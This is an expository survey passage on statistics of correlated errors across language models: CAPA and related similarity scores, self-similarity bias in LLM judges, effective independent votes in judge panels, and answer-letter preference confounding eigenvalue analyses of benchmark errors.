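| Score | Corrects for accuracy | Separates different mistakes | Uses probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions both right or both wrong | no | no | no |
| Share of answers that match | no | yes | no |
| Cohen's kappa or Scott's pi on the chosen options | no | yes | no |
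| Error consistency | yes | no | no |
| Pearson correlation of errors | yes | no | no |
| Divergence between probabilities | no | yes | yes |
| CAPA | yes | yes | yes |

Cohen's kappa can also compare the chosen options directly, but it then estimates chance agreement from how often each model uses each category. That makes sense when two doctors sort patients by diagnosis, but not for a multiple-choice test, where option A on one question is unrelated to option A on the next and the examiner could put the options in any order.

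*What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025) used CAPA to compare a model's answers to the same questions in different languages. It gives an example in which two sets of answers to six questions are both right on the first five and wrong in different ways on the sixth. Kappa on the chosen options is 0.71, and error consistency is 1, its maximum. With three options per question, CAPA is 0.43.

Scott's pi resembles Cohen's kappa but assumes that both models answer at the same underlying rates. On two-option questions, one pair of models might have accuracies of 20% and 80%, while both models in another pair are 50% accurate. If each pair agrees half the time, pi is zero for both. But the unequal pair should agree only 32% of the time by chance. A chance term based on each model's own accuracy accounts for this and gives that pair a score of 0.26.

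Goel and colleagues found the Pearson correlation harder to extend to probabilities. Divergence measures, such as the Jensen–Shannon distance, compare the models' full probability distributions. But two accurate models both put most of their probability on the right answer, so they appear similar even when they make different mistakes.

Klein and colleagues think their criticisms of error consistency also apply to CAPA. One is that a difference in accuracy between two models limits how high their score can be. If one model is 90% accurate and the other is 70% accurate, their CAPA on four-option questions can't exceed 0.44. Small samples also make the score unreliable. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for error consistency was still about 0.2 wide with 400 questions.

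CAPA also needs a list of answer options. For free-form answers, Goel and colleagues suggest checking whether the answers match exactly and treating the chance of an identical wrong answer as zero. If two models made the same common arithmetic mistake, it would then count as similarity beyond chance. Tieman and Markou treat CAPA as undefined for numeric answers.

### Popular wrong options

CAPA's main weakness is its assumption that all wrong options are equally attractive. Goel and colleagues chose this over ignoring the number of options, which would amount to assuming that two models that are both wrong always choose the same option. But equal attractiveness is the other extreme, because the wrong answers of two unrelated models drawn to the same options match least often when all the wrong options are equally popular. Any wrong option that is more popular than the others therefore raises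 such a pair's score above zero.

Suppose one distractor draws 75% of the wrong answers on every four-option question, and two unrelated models err independently. If both are 80% accurate, their CAPA is 0.03 instead of zero. If both are 30% accurate, it is 0.17, because they have many more joint errors. Differences in difficulty between questions raise CAPA further. In the opening section, two unrelated models that erred only on the hardest third of the questions had 120 joint errors. With the same popular distractor, they would match on about 71 of these, and their CAPA would be 0.40, the same as for A and B.

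Real distractors are often this uneven. *FinExam-10K* (2026), a test built from professional finance exams, examined 369 hard questions that at least one model in its panel had missed. On the median question, 92% of the wrong answers went to a single option, compared with about 61% if the models had chosen at random. The concentration exceeded the random level on 346 of the 369 questions. Exam writers design distractors around plausible mistakes, so this result may reflect the exams more than the models. In *Mind's Eye* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, the models' wrong answers were spread roughly evenly. The size of the error in CAPA therefore depends on the test.

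Tieman and Markou measured the problem on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. Wrong answers from two different models matched up to 3.2 times as often as they would if wrong answers were spread evenly. Tieman and Markou also compared CAPA with their own score, which uses other models' wrong answers to estimate the chance of a match. CAPA gave higher values for the same pairs, but the two scores ranked the pairs almost identically, with rank correlations from 0.93 to 1.00. A CAPA matrix can therefore still show which pairs are most similar on a test, but a value above zero is not evidence that two models are related.

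### Judges that favour similar models

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether models that grade other models favour those similar to themselves. They selected 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions that make sense without answer options, and asked 39 models each one with and without the options. They computed the similarity scores from the multiple-choice answers. Nine judge models marked the free-form answers right or wrong without seeing the answer key.

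All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. An appendix to the paper gives 0.90 for CAPA and 0.85 for error consistency, so the simpler score shows much the same pattern. Much of this correlation could come from accuracy, because good models deserve higher marks and tend to resemble capable judges. With accuracy held fixed, the correlations fell to between 0.35 (Llama 3.3 70B) and 0.65 (Llama 3.1 8B), but all nine remained statistically significant. At equal accuracy, models that scored 0.1 higher on CAPA received marks between 4 and 12 percentage points higher.

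These controls used accuracy on the multiple-choice version, while the judges marked free-form answers. Goel and colleagues noticed that the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models did unusually well on the free-form version. Five of the nine judges came from those two families, so some of their apparent favouritism towards related models may reflect better answers from those models. This is less likely to explain the results for the Llama and Ministral judges.

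As in the judging test by Kim and colleagues, shared mistakes alone could raise the marks a judge gives here. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied a task that depends more on taste, choosing the better of two responses to an open-ended prompt. They collected 9,312 judgments from four model families, and no judge assessed its own text.

How much more a judge supports its own family than the others depends on response quality as well as bias. In Awuni and colleagues' data, this gap correlated at 0.95 with the quality of the families' responses. Used as a measure of bias, it made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi almost neutral, mainly because Qwen wrote better responses. The researchers then compared each family's support from its own judge with its support from the other judges. All four families did better with their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.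 Judges also found text from their own family easier to predict, and controlling for this predictability shrank the family effect by 61%. Familiarity may therefore explain much of the preference, although the study did not manipulate familiarity.

Evidence on judges' preference for their own text is mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges of medical answers ranked their own family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. One of the two was the judge's own, so the result may reflect a preference for its own text, for related models' text, or both. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found four capable models that favoured other models' outputs over their own when quality was equal. One was Llama 3.3 70B, the judge with the weakest similarity effect in the study by Goel and colleagues.

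### Learning from a different model

Differences between models may also help when one trains another. In weak-to-strong training, developers train a larger model on labels from a smaller one that has already learned the task. Goel and colleagues paired four small models with three larger ones and trained all 12 pairs on 15 tasks. On average, the larger models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, surpassing the smaller models' 79.2%.

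The supervised models gained more on tasks where they had been less similar to their supervisors before training, with a correlation of −0.85 between CAPA and the gain. Controlling for the accuracy gap between the two models weakened the correlation to −0.35, so the gap accounted for much of it. The tasks had two answer choices, and on such tasks CAPA provided little information beyond error consistency.

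To find out where the gains came from, Goel and colleagues also trained each larger model on the true answers. On test questions that this version got wrong but the supervisor got right, the model trained on the supervisor's labels was correct 42% of the time. On questions that both the supervisor and the version trained on true answers got wrong, it was correct about 12% of the time. The larger models had therefore learned some of what their supervisors knew, in addition to using their own knowledge.

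### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group, which limits the effect of accuracy gaps. Average CAPA rose with accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, and on MMLU-Pro, where it rose in all 14 subjects.

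Growing confidence could produce such a rise, since more confident models get higher CAPA scores for the same choices. It can't be the whole explanation, because error consistency and the version of CAPA without probabilities also rose. The Jensen–Shannon distance showed no clear trend. Popular wrong options could explain the rise only if they attracted accurate models more strongly than weak ones, because options equally popular with both would inflate the scores of weak models most.

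Question difficulty is harder to rule out. Goel and colleagues grouped the questions by how many models had missed them and found that average similarity was almost the same in every group, though slightly higher for the hardest questions. They concluded that difficulty was not a significant cause of the trend. But those averages combined models of all accuracies, so they don't show whether similarity still rises with accuracy among equally hard questions. Jo and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of each question and found much less excess correlation on the same leaderboard.

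The trend was steeper among instruction-tuned models than among base models, which have had no instruction tuning. Goel and colleagues suggest this may be because developers used similar instruction data. However, the instruction-tuned models were also overconfident, while the base models' probabilities were well calibrated, and that difference alone could raise CAPA.

A smaller comparison shows that CAPA can be a poor indicator of a common developer. Falcon3 Mamba 7B and Falcon3 7B come from the same developer but have different architectures. Their base versions scored 0.06 with each other, higher than either did with Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral 7B. Their instruction-tuned versions scored 0.11 with each other, but Falcon3 7B scored higher with the two models from other companies, at 0.17 with Llama and 0.16 with Mistral.

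Goel and colleagues see the overall trend as a risk for oversight, but a score that corrects for accuracy does not give the rate of joint failure. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split that rate into a part due to the models' error rates, e₁ and e₂, and a part due to the correlation of their errors:

joint error rate = e₁ × e₂ + phi × √(e₁(1 − e₁)) × √(e₂(1 − e₂))

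For A and B, the two parts are 4% and 8%. Replacing B with an equally accurate model whose errors correlate with A's at 0.4 would cut the rate from 12% to 10.4%. Replacing B instead with a 90% accurate model would cut the rate to 8%, even if the correlation stayed at 0.5.

Gorbett and colleagues found the same pattern in 15 open models assessing true and false claims. They used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models still accepted 8.9% of the false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another type of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse, accepting 8.9% of the false claims while same-family pairs accepted 8.4%.

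## Nine model judges worth about two independent votes

The joint error rate describes one pair of models. A panel of nine judges has 36 pairs, and whoever runs it usually wants one figure for the whole panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated that nine well-known models from seven families were worth about two independent judges.

### From 36 correlations to one number

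Kohli used a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys in which neighbours tend to give similar answers. Consider the share of the panel that errs on each question. If k equally accurate judges erred independently, the variance of that share would be a single judge's variance divided by k. Correlated errors multiply it by 1 + (k − 1) × mean phi, where phi is the correlation between two judges' errors. The effective number of votes is the size of the independent panel that would have the same variance:

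effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean phi) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Kohli says the formula assumes that all pairs are about equally correlated. Strictly, only the mean correlation affects this variance, as long as the judges have similar error rates. On Kohli's main dataset, the error rates ranged from 28% to 36%.

As a check, Kohli divided nine by the largest eigenvalue of the phi matrix, which measures the strongest pattern of shared error. This eigenvalue would be 1 if the errors were uncorrelated and 9 if they were identical. It was 4.17, which gives 9 / 4.17 = 2.16 votes. Because the pattern can give some judges more weight than others, this version doesn't assume equal correlations, but it ignores every other pattern. Suppose four judges were copies of one model and the other five were copies of an unrelated model. The eigenvalue version would give 1.8 votes and the Kish formula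 1.98, although the panel would contain two independent votes.

If mean phi stays at 0.391, adding judges raises the Kish figure toward a limit of 1 / 0.391, or 2.56. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) had already derived limits of this kind for estimates with correlated errors. The 2.56 limit applies only to panels with the same mean correlation, although Kohli concludes that no panel of current models can exceed about 2.6 votes. Adding a tenth judge whose errors were uncorrelated with the others' would lower mean phi to 0.313 and raise the figure to 2.62.

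The figure also depends on the formula. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 judges on items from the same three datasets as Kohli. The Kish formula gave 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 votes, in each case fewer than for Kohli's nine judges. The participation ratio, which uses all the eigenvalues, gave 3.54, 4.38 and 3.79 for the same errors. It is higher because it depends on the squares of the correlations, and squaring a correlation of 0.5 reduces it to 0.25.

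### What the panel got right

Kohli took 1,000 items from each of three datasets in ChaosNLI, a collection that Nie, Zhou and Bansal presented in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions* (2020). In two of them, MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads a short text and decides whether a statement follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. For example, the judge might decide whether it follows that a woman wearing headphones is listening to music. In AlphaNLI, the judge chooses which of two events better explains how a story ends. Nie and colleagues collected 100 human labels per item, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. Kohli also tested the panel on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses and the right answer is fixed in advance.

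| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean phi | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective votes (Kish) | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The prediction for independent judges is based on the reasoning behind Condorcet's jury theorem. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) state that if AI advisers are independent and each is right more often than chance, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the panel grows. Kohli's judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI, the main dataset. On questions with two options, the majority of nine independent judges with that accuracy would be right 87% of the time. MNLI has three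 labels, so wrong votes can split. Kohli simulated independent judges with the real judges' patterns of error on these labels, and their vote was right about 94% of the time.

The real panel scored 22 points lower than that. It still beat its average member by 4.5 points, but its best member did almost as well as the panel on MNLI and clearly better on the other tasks. However, finding the best member requires an answer key, and the best member differed between tasks, with Qwen3-32B leading on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI.

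All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the MNLI items, whereas Kohli expected fewer than one if they were independent. All nine were right on 290, compared with about 29 for independent judges with the same error rates. The panel was unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of those, so all nine gave the same wrong answer on 29 items. On the other 681 items, the panel was right 63.1% of the time. A unanimous verdict was therefore more reliable than a split one, but much less reliable than one from independent judges, which Kohli estimates would be wrong about 0.02% of the time.

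The effective number of votes doesn't determine a panel's accuracy. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from language models, points out that pairwise correlations alone don't determine the accuracy of even a three-member majority vote, which also depends on how often all three members are right together. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, a panel of 21 judge configurations had a mean error correlation of 0.36 and was worth about 2.6 independent votes, but it still outperformed every member.

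### Separating difficulty from other dependence

Some of the correlation must come from item difficulty. Kohli measured difficulty by human disagreement, sorting the items into three equal groups by how evenly the 100 people had spread their labels. The simulation behind the 94% figure drew each vote independently, using that judge's error pattern within the item's group. This adjustment for difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between predicted and actual accuracy. Using ten groups raised that to 13.5% on MNLI and to as much as a third on the other datasets.

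Kohli also ran a permutation test that shuffled each judge's errors among the items within each group, independently of the other judges. This preserved every judge's error rate in each group but broke any other link between the judges. Over 10,000 shuffles, mean phi averaged 0.060 and never reached the observed 0.391. Differences between the groups therefore account for only a small part of the correlation.

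But this result depends on whether the items that people disagree on are also the ones that are hard for models. The two groups seem to overlap somewhat in Kohli's data. Of the 51 items that all nine judges missed, 36 came from the third of items that people disagreed on most, and only five from the third they disagreed on least. Yet on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 independent votes. Kohli takes this as evidence that ambiguity is not the explanation. That does make ambiguity to people an unlikely explanation, but items that are clear to people can still be hard for models.

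Other studies give reasons to doubt the measure. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of how models grade short answers, found that agreement between human graders did not reliably predict how well models agreed with those graders. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models' estimates of question difficulty converged with one another but differed from the difficulty students actually had. However, the accuracy of the older models that Nie and colleagues tested fell from about 90% on the items with the most human agreement to about 50% on those with the least.

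Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, compared commercial systems for recognising emotions, speech and sentiment. On face images, the systems failed together more often than they would if their errors were independent, at every level of human disagreement. In a smaller study of skin images, the excess disappeared where two dermatologists had both been right. They argue that how hard an image is depends on who is looking at it. They also fitted a baseline in which a small share of items is much harder for every system, and it matched the observed outcomes better than a baseline of independent errors. But they note that those items could be hard for every system because of the data or the way developers build the systems.

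If human disagreement is a poor measure of difficulty for models, each of Kohli's groups mixes items that are easy for models with items that are hard. Shuffling then removes correlation caused by difficulty, and the test counts it as another kind of dependence. Differences in difficulty alone could produce the mean phi of 0.391 if the judges' error rate varied across items with a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points. The differences between Kohli's three groups correspond to a standard deviation of only about 11 points.

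*Unanimously Bullish* describes a statistical model that can test this possibility. Each item has its own probability of a correct vote, and the judges vote independently given that probability. With Kohli's average accuracy and mean phi, the model predicts that all nine judges will be wrong on 47 of 1,000 items and right on 288. Kohli observed 51 and 290. The model also predicts that at least five judges will be right on 71% of the items, close to the panel's actual accuracy of 72.0%. The model's spread of difficulty is fitted to the observed phi, so the match doesn't prove that difficulty is the cause, but it does mean that the number of judges who fail on each item can't rule difficulty out.

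Using human disagreement to adjust for difficulty therefore probably leaves too much of the effect of difficulty in the remaining correlation. Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from other models' mistakes, which may remove correlation caused by flaws the models share.

The answer key may also account for some of the judges' shared errors. Nie and colleagues chose their MNLI and SNLI items because only three of the five original annotators had agreed on a label. When a second group of 100 people labelled a sample of the MNLI items, their majority matched the first group's on only 86%, which is below the 94% predicted for independent judges. On a nearly tied item, all the judges that choose the slightly less popular label count as wrong. The answer key can't be the whole explanation, because mean phi was even higher on RewardBench, which doesn't use a majority vote as its key.

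### Possible causes

Kohli's study measures dependence between the judges but does not identify its cause, and it offers little evidence that sharing a developer is the main one. The two OpenAI models' errors correlated at 0.437 and the two Meta models' at 0.435, compared with an average of 0.389 for pairs from different families. The three highest correlations were all between models from different families, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.603. Two same-family pairs are too few to estimate a family effect, and a high correlation between families could come from overlapping training data, distillation or similar ability.

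On about half of the 51 items that every judge missed, the main mistake was to call the statement a contradiction, although only 16.5% of all items had that label. One possible reason is that the human annotators and the judges received different instructions. Nie and colleagues told annotators to use "contradiction" for statements that were definitely incorrect, while Kohli's prompt named the three labels without defining them. If the judges apply the word more loosely, they will make the same errors even without a common origin. Kohli tried a reworded prompt, a different label order and a higher sampling temperature, and the panel was worth 2.15 to 2.17 independent votes each time. Asking the judges to reason before answering lowered the figure to 1.94.

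*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and another type of automated judge. It lists four possible causes: overly literal reading, unstated grading conventions, shared training and disagreement among human raters. It says that its data cannot distinguish between them, and neither can Kohli's. Kohli recommends using models that process information in different ways, but nobody has shown that similar processing is what limits this panel.

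### Comparison with people

Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth 5.79 votes on MNLI, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on AlphaNLI, about twice as many as the models. ChaosNLI provides only the number of people who chose each label, so Kohli simulated the panels by drawing ten labels at random for each item. The simulated people were independent on any given item, but ten of them were still worth only four to six votes because some items divide people more than others, and the resulting correlation lowers the Kish estimate. Random draws also remove any habits that real annotators may have across items, such as reading every statement strictly. The comparison is good evidence that the models' errors are more correlated than independent draws from human opinion would be, but not that a real panel of ten people would do as well as the simulated ones.

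Li and colleagues compared judges with people in another way. They measured how far the mix of labels from all 32 judges was from the mix that people gave, then calculated how many randomly drawn human labels would come equally close. The result was 2.3 labels for MNLI, 3.8 for SNLI and 3.4 for AlphaNLI. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth at most about 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7 human labels.

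### Counting the votes differently

A panel can give some judges' votes more weight than others. Kohli weighted judges by their accuracy, measured against the answer key, and raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI only from 72.0% to 72.2%. Kohli also tried the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates the correct labels and each judge's error pattern together, without an answer key. It lowered accuracy on MNLI to 70.7% but raised it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%. The AlphaNLI gain was the best result from either method, and it closed about 11% of the gap to the accuracy predicted for independent judges. A third method, which used the correlations between judges to set the weights, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI.

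Kohli's experiments are too narrow to establish the paper's conclusion that the judges are the bottleneck and that no weighting scheme can overcome it. Both accuracy weighting and Dawid–Skene assume that judges err independently once the true label is known, so they treat agreement caused by a shared mistake as strong evidence. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses a method that estimates how each pair of judges votes together, and lets that pattern depend on which of the two labels is true. With six judges, the method reached 90% accuracy at deciding whether a passage answered a question, compared with 82% for weighted voting and 80% for a simple majority. It also did better on toxicity and summarisation.

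*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) modelled shared influences on judges' scores, such as a preference for long answers, and reduced error by up to 26.8% across 12 benchmarks. Neither method has a reported result on Kohli's votes, so it is unknown how much of the 22-point gap they could close.

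## How answer-letter preference can look like shared ignorance

Kohli calculated an eigenvalue from the correlations between judges. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, used a correctness matrix to correlate the questions with one another and find out why models disagree. Researchers often take disagreement as a sign of missing knowledge. For example, *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* uses disagreement within a small group of models to estimate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. If this interpretation is right, a model should get questions that need the same knowledge right or wrong together. A model that never learned much organic chemistry, say, should miss most of the questions about it.

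### Correlating questions instead of models

Two models correlate strongly when they miss the same questions, and two questions correlate strongly when the same models miss both. A table of 24 models and 391 questions has 276 pairs of models and 76,245 pairs of questions, but both sets of correlations reflect the same patterns in the table. If two near-identical models share mistakes that no other model makes, the models will correlate unusually strongly and the questions involved will form a cluster. Questions can therefore cluster because of what they are about or because of which models are in the sample.

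Ali's hypothesis was about questions, so correlating the questions tests it directly. The method also works for a single model. Each row of the table is then one pass through all the questions, with some randomness in the model's answers.

### Telling patterns from noise

Ali used the eigenvalues of the questions' correlation matrix to look for clusters of questions. Each question contributes one unit of variation, and an eigenvalue measures how many questions' worth of variation a single pattern accounts for. If every model gets a set of 30 questions either all right or all wrong, and those questions are uncorrelated with the rest, they produce an eigenvalue of 30. Every eigenvalue should be 1 if no questions are correlated.

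That is true only with unlimited data. Over 100 passes, some unconnected questions will rise and fall together by chance, and the largest eigenvalue picks out the strongest of these coincidences. The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the range of eigenvalues that noise alone produces in a large table. The upper edge of the range is:

edge = (1 + √(questions / passes))²

*Cleaning large correlation matrices* (2016) explains that the spread of the eigenvalues depends on the ratio of variables to observations, here questions to passes. For 173 questions and 100 passes, the upper edge of the noise eigenvalues is (1 + √1.73)², or 5.36, so a pattern that accounts for as much variance as five questions could easily be noise. With 10,000 passes, the edge would fall to 1.28.

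### Repeated answers from one model

Ali found no detectable structure in 12 runs in which a single model drew each answer independently. The model's errors could still be consistent. When Qwen2.5-7B missed a question it sometimes got right, it picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But missing one question in a pass did not make it more likely to miss another.

We should expect this, because the model's weights stayed the same and it answered each question separately. Gaps in its knowledge also stay the same in every pass, so they lower its accuracy on some questions without making its answers to those questions vary together. This test therefore cannot find them in one model's repeated answers.

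Structure did appear when all the questions in a pass shared a random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. Suppose the program picks an answer by drawing a number between 0 and 1, and the model has a 70% chance of being right on each of two questions. A shared seed can produce the same draw for both. If draws below 0.7 then give the right answer on both, the model will always get both right or both wrong, so its results on the two questions correlate perfectly, whatever the questions are about. If draws above 0.3 give the right answer on the second question instead, the correlation is −0.43.

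A shared few-shot prompt, which shows the model several worked examples before the question, had a similar effect. If the examples change from pass to pass, a helpful set can improve many answers at once. Examples can also change which letters a model favours. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this by placing the correct answer under each letter in turn. Adding five examples widened the gap between Qwen3-1.7B's best and worst letters from 15 to 57 percentage points, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 1.6 to 10.1. To avoid these artefacts, researchers can give each question in each pass its own seed, and either use the same examples in every pass or choose them separately for each question.

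### One skill as the null model

When the rows are different models, independence is the wrong null model, because stronger models tend to get more questions right, which makes scores on different questions correlate positively. A large first eigenvalue may only show that the models differ in ability. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) found that all 22 benchmarks it examined had more structure than independent answers would produce. By the participation ratio, SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, had 7.9 dimensions, compared with about 106 for independent answers.

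Brandenburg (2024), in *Factor retention in ordered categorical variables*, describes a method in which the analyst adds each factor to the null model once it has been found, then tests the next eigenvalue. Ali likewise used a null model in which the models already differ in one skill. It comes from item response theory, which Jo and colleagues used to adjust for difficulty:

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (skill − difficulty)))

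Each language model has one skill value, and each question has its own difficulty and slope. A language model whose skill equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of being right. With a slope of 1.71, the median in one of Ali's fits, a language model whose skill is one unit above the difficulty has an 85% chance. Ali fitted this statistical model to the answers, used it to simulate new answers many times, and compared the real eigenvalues with the simulated ones. Ali also used the Rasch model, which gives every question the same slope, and a version that adds a minimum chance of success to account for lucky guesses.

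The simulations are necessary because right-or-wrong data can produce a second factor even when there is only one skill. Suppose the best 20% of models solve two hard questions and the best 80% solve two easy ones. The hard questions correlate perfectly with each other, as do the easy ones, but a hard question and an easy one correlate at 0.25. The four eigenvalues are 2.5, 1.5, 0 and 0. The second factor separates hard questions from easy ones, although a single ranking of the models determines which questions each model gets right.

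*On the Relevance of Assumptions Associated with Classical Factor Analytic Approaches* reports a simulation in which factor analysis generally found too many factors in data scored as right or wrong. Sha and Zhao estimate that eigenvalues calculated from such data indicate about twice as many dimensions as there are.

### A factor that followed the letter

Ali gave 24 models 500 MMLU questions in four option orders, rotated so that each option appeared once under each letter. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) explains how rotation separates a preference for a letter from a preference for an answer. A model that always picks the same answer chooses each letter once over the four orders, while a model that always picks A chooses a different answer each time.

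With the answer options in their first order, the second eigenvalue was 49.9. When the options were reordered, the pattern followed the answer letter. If it had reflected knowledge, the same questions should have stayed together. Three models chose one letter in more than half of their replies, while no other model chose any letter in more than 35%.

| Model | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
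| Llama-3.2-1B | 81% | 4% | 9% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 23% | 6% | 12% | 58% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 7% | 20% | 17% | 56% |

A model that nearly always answers A is usually right when A is correct and wrong when it isn't, so questions with the same correct letter correlate across models. One model out of 24 can have a large effect because it may supply most of the variation on easy questions. For example, if Llama-3.2-1B misses two questions that every other model gets right, the correlation between those questions is 1.

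Removing Llama-3.2-1B cut the second eigenvalue to 35.0, below the 99th percentile of 40.1 under the one-skill model with guessing. It is still above the Marchenko–Pastur edge, which can't exceed about 32 for 23 models and at most 500 questions. An analyst who assumed independence would therefore have counted a second dimension, even though one skill could produce an eigenvalue that large. A small excess remained in the later eigenvalues, with the fourth exceeding its 99th percentile by 0.35.

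Ali also fitted a one-skill model in which letter preferences influence partly known answers as well as guesses. In 99.5% of the datasets simulated from it, the second eigenvalue exceeded the 99th percentile under the one-skill model that allows only for guessing, so letter preference can look like a second skill. However, the fitted model failed a check that Ali had set before running it: it did not reproduce the number of option orders in which the language models answered each question correctly. We therefore can't use it to establish how much of the real pattern letter preference explains.

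### Letter preference in a matrix of models

The same habit can distort a similarity matrix of models. Suppose Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-1.7B knew nothing and guessed letters in the proportions above, on a test whose correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. Because both favour D, their errors would correlate at 0.17, and when both were wrong they would choose the same answer nearly half the time, instead of the third expected if they guessed evenly. Under the same assumptions, the errors of SmolLM2-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B would correlate at −0.19 because the two models favour different letters. Neither correlation would be evidence about the models' origins.

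Ali did not test whether letter preference affects analyses of shared wrong answers, such as the one by Kim and colleagues. Letter preference is probably a smaller problem for stronger models. In the position-bias tests by Li and colleagues, the gap between the best and worst letters on English questions asked without examples was 15.3 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Models that reasoned at length before answering had almost none of this bias. But GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points on Chinese questions, even with a prompt to think step by step.

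Ding (2026, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*) compared how often two models gave the same wrong answer with the rate expected from each model's letter preferences. GPT-4.1, for example, chose D only about 15% of the time, even after Ding shuffled the options. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same wrong answer on 10 of the 15 questions they both missed (67%), compared with an expected 31%. For GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was 10 of 14 (71%), compared with an expected 38%. Letter preferences alone probably do not explain these matches, but tempting distractors or faulty answer keys could, and the samples are small.

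Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, fitted a statistical model to the answers of 189 language models. Adding a term for each language model's preference for certain answer positions improved the statistical model's accuracy in predicting whether answers were right by only 0.2 percentage points, from 83.8% to 84.0%. This may understate the effect of position, because the version without that term already had another term for position-based guessing. A strong preference in one language model can dominate the second eigenvalue in a sample of 24, even if such preferences matter little across 189.

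Counting how often each model chooses each letter is an easy first check, and it was enough to identify the three models in the table. Rotating the options is a better test of whether a pattern follows letters or content, but with four options it requires four times as many answers.

### Right in all four orders

Ali next counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in all four orders. A model that always guesses A is right in only one order, so none of those guesses count as correct. A model that guesses at random would succeed on one question in 256.

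This left 391 questions on which the models differed. Their second eigenvalue was 29.0, above the Marchenko–Pastur edge of 25.4, but about 28% of the datasets simulated from the one-skill model had a larger one. The fourth eigenvalue was 20.8, below the edge but larger than in about 99% of the simulations. The edge, which assumes independence, can therefore be too strict as well as too lenient. It can be too strict because the eigenvalues add up to the number of questions, so a large skill factor leaves less variation for the others.

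A combined test of the later eigenvalues gave p-values of 0.026 against the one-skill model and 0.041 against the Rasch version. A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the model being tested is true. Both values are below Ali's significance threshold of 0.05, but the evidence for anything beyond one skill is marginal. It disappeared when Ali dropped the 217 questions to which at least one model had given an unreadable reply, although dropping so many questions makes any pattern harder to detect.

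The excess depended on two pairs of near-duplicate models, Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B. Removing either model from each pair raised the p-value to at least 0.22. When Ali removed two models outside these pairs, the result stayed significant against the one-skill model in 90% of the 190 possible combinations. Llama-3.2-1B also contributed to the excess. Anyone looking for clusters of questions should therefore repeat the analysis with only one model from each group of closely related models.

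Ali then compared the language models again. For each question, Ali subtracted the one-skill model's prediction from the actual result, then correlated these differences for every pair of language models.

| Pair | Residual correlation | Rank among 276 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini | 0.40 | 1 |
| Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B | 0.27 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 and v0.3 | 0.20 | 3 |
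| Mistral-7B v0.3 and Llama-3-8B | 0.19 | 4 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 and Zephyr-7B | 0.17 | 5 |
| Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B | 0.03 | 37 |

The average over all pairs was −0.04. It is slightly negative because the analysis estimates each question's difficulty from the same 24 models, so if some models do better than predicted on a question, others must do worse.

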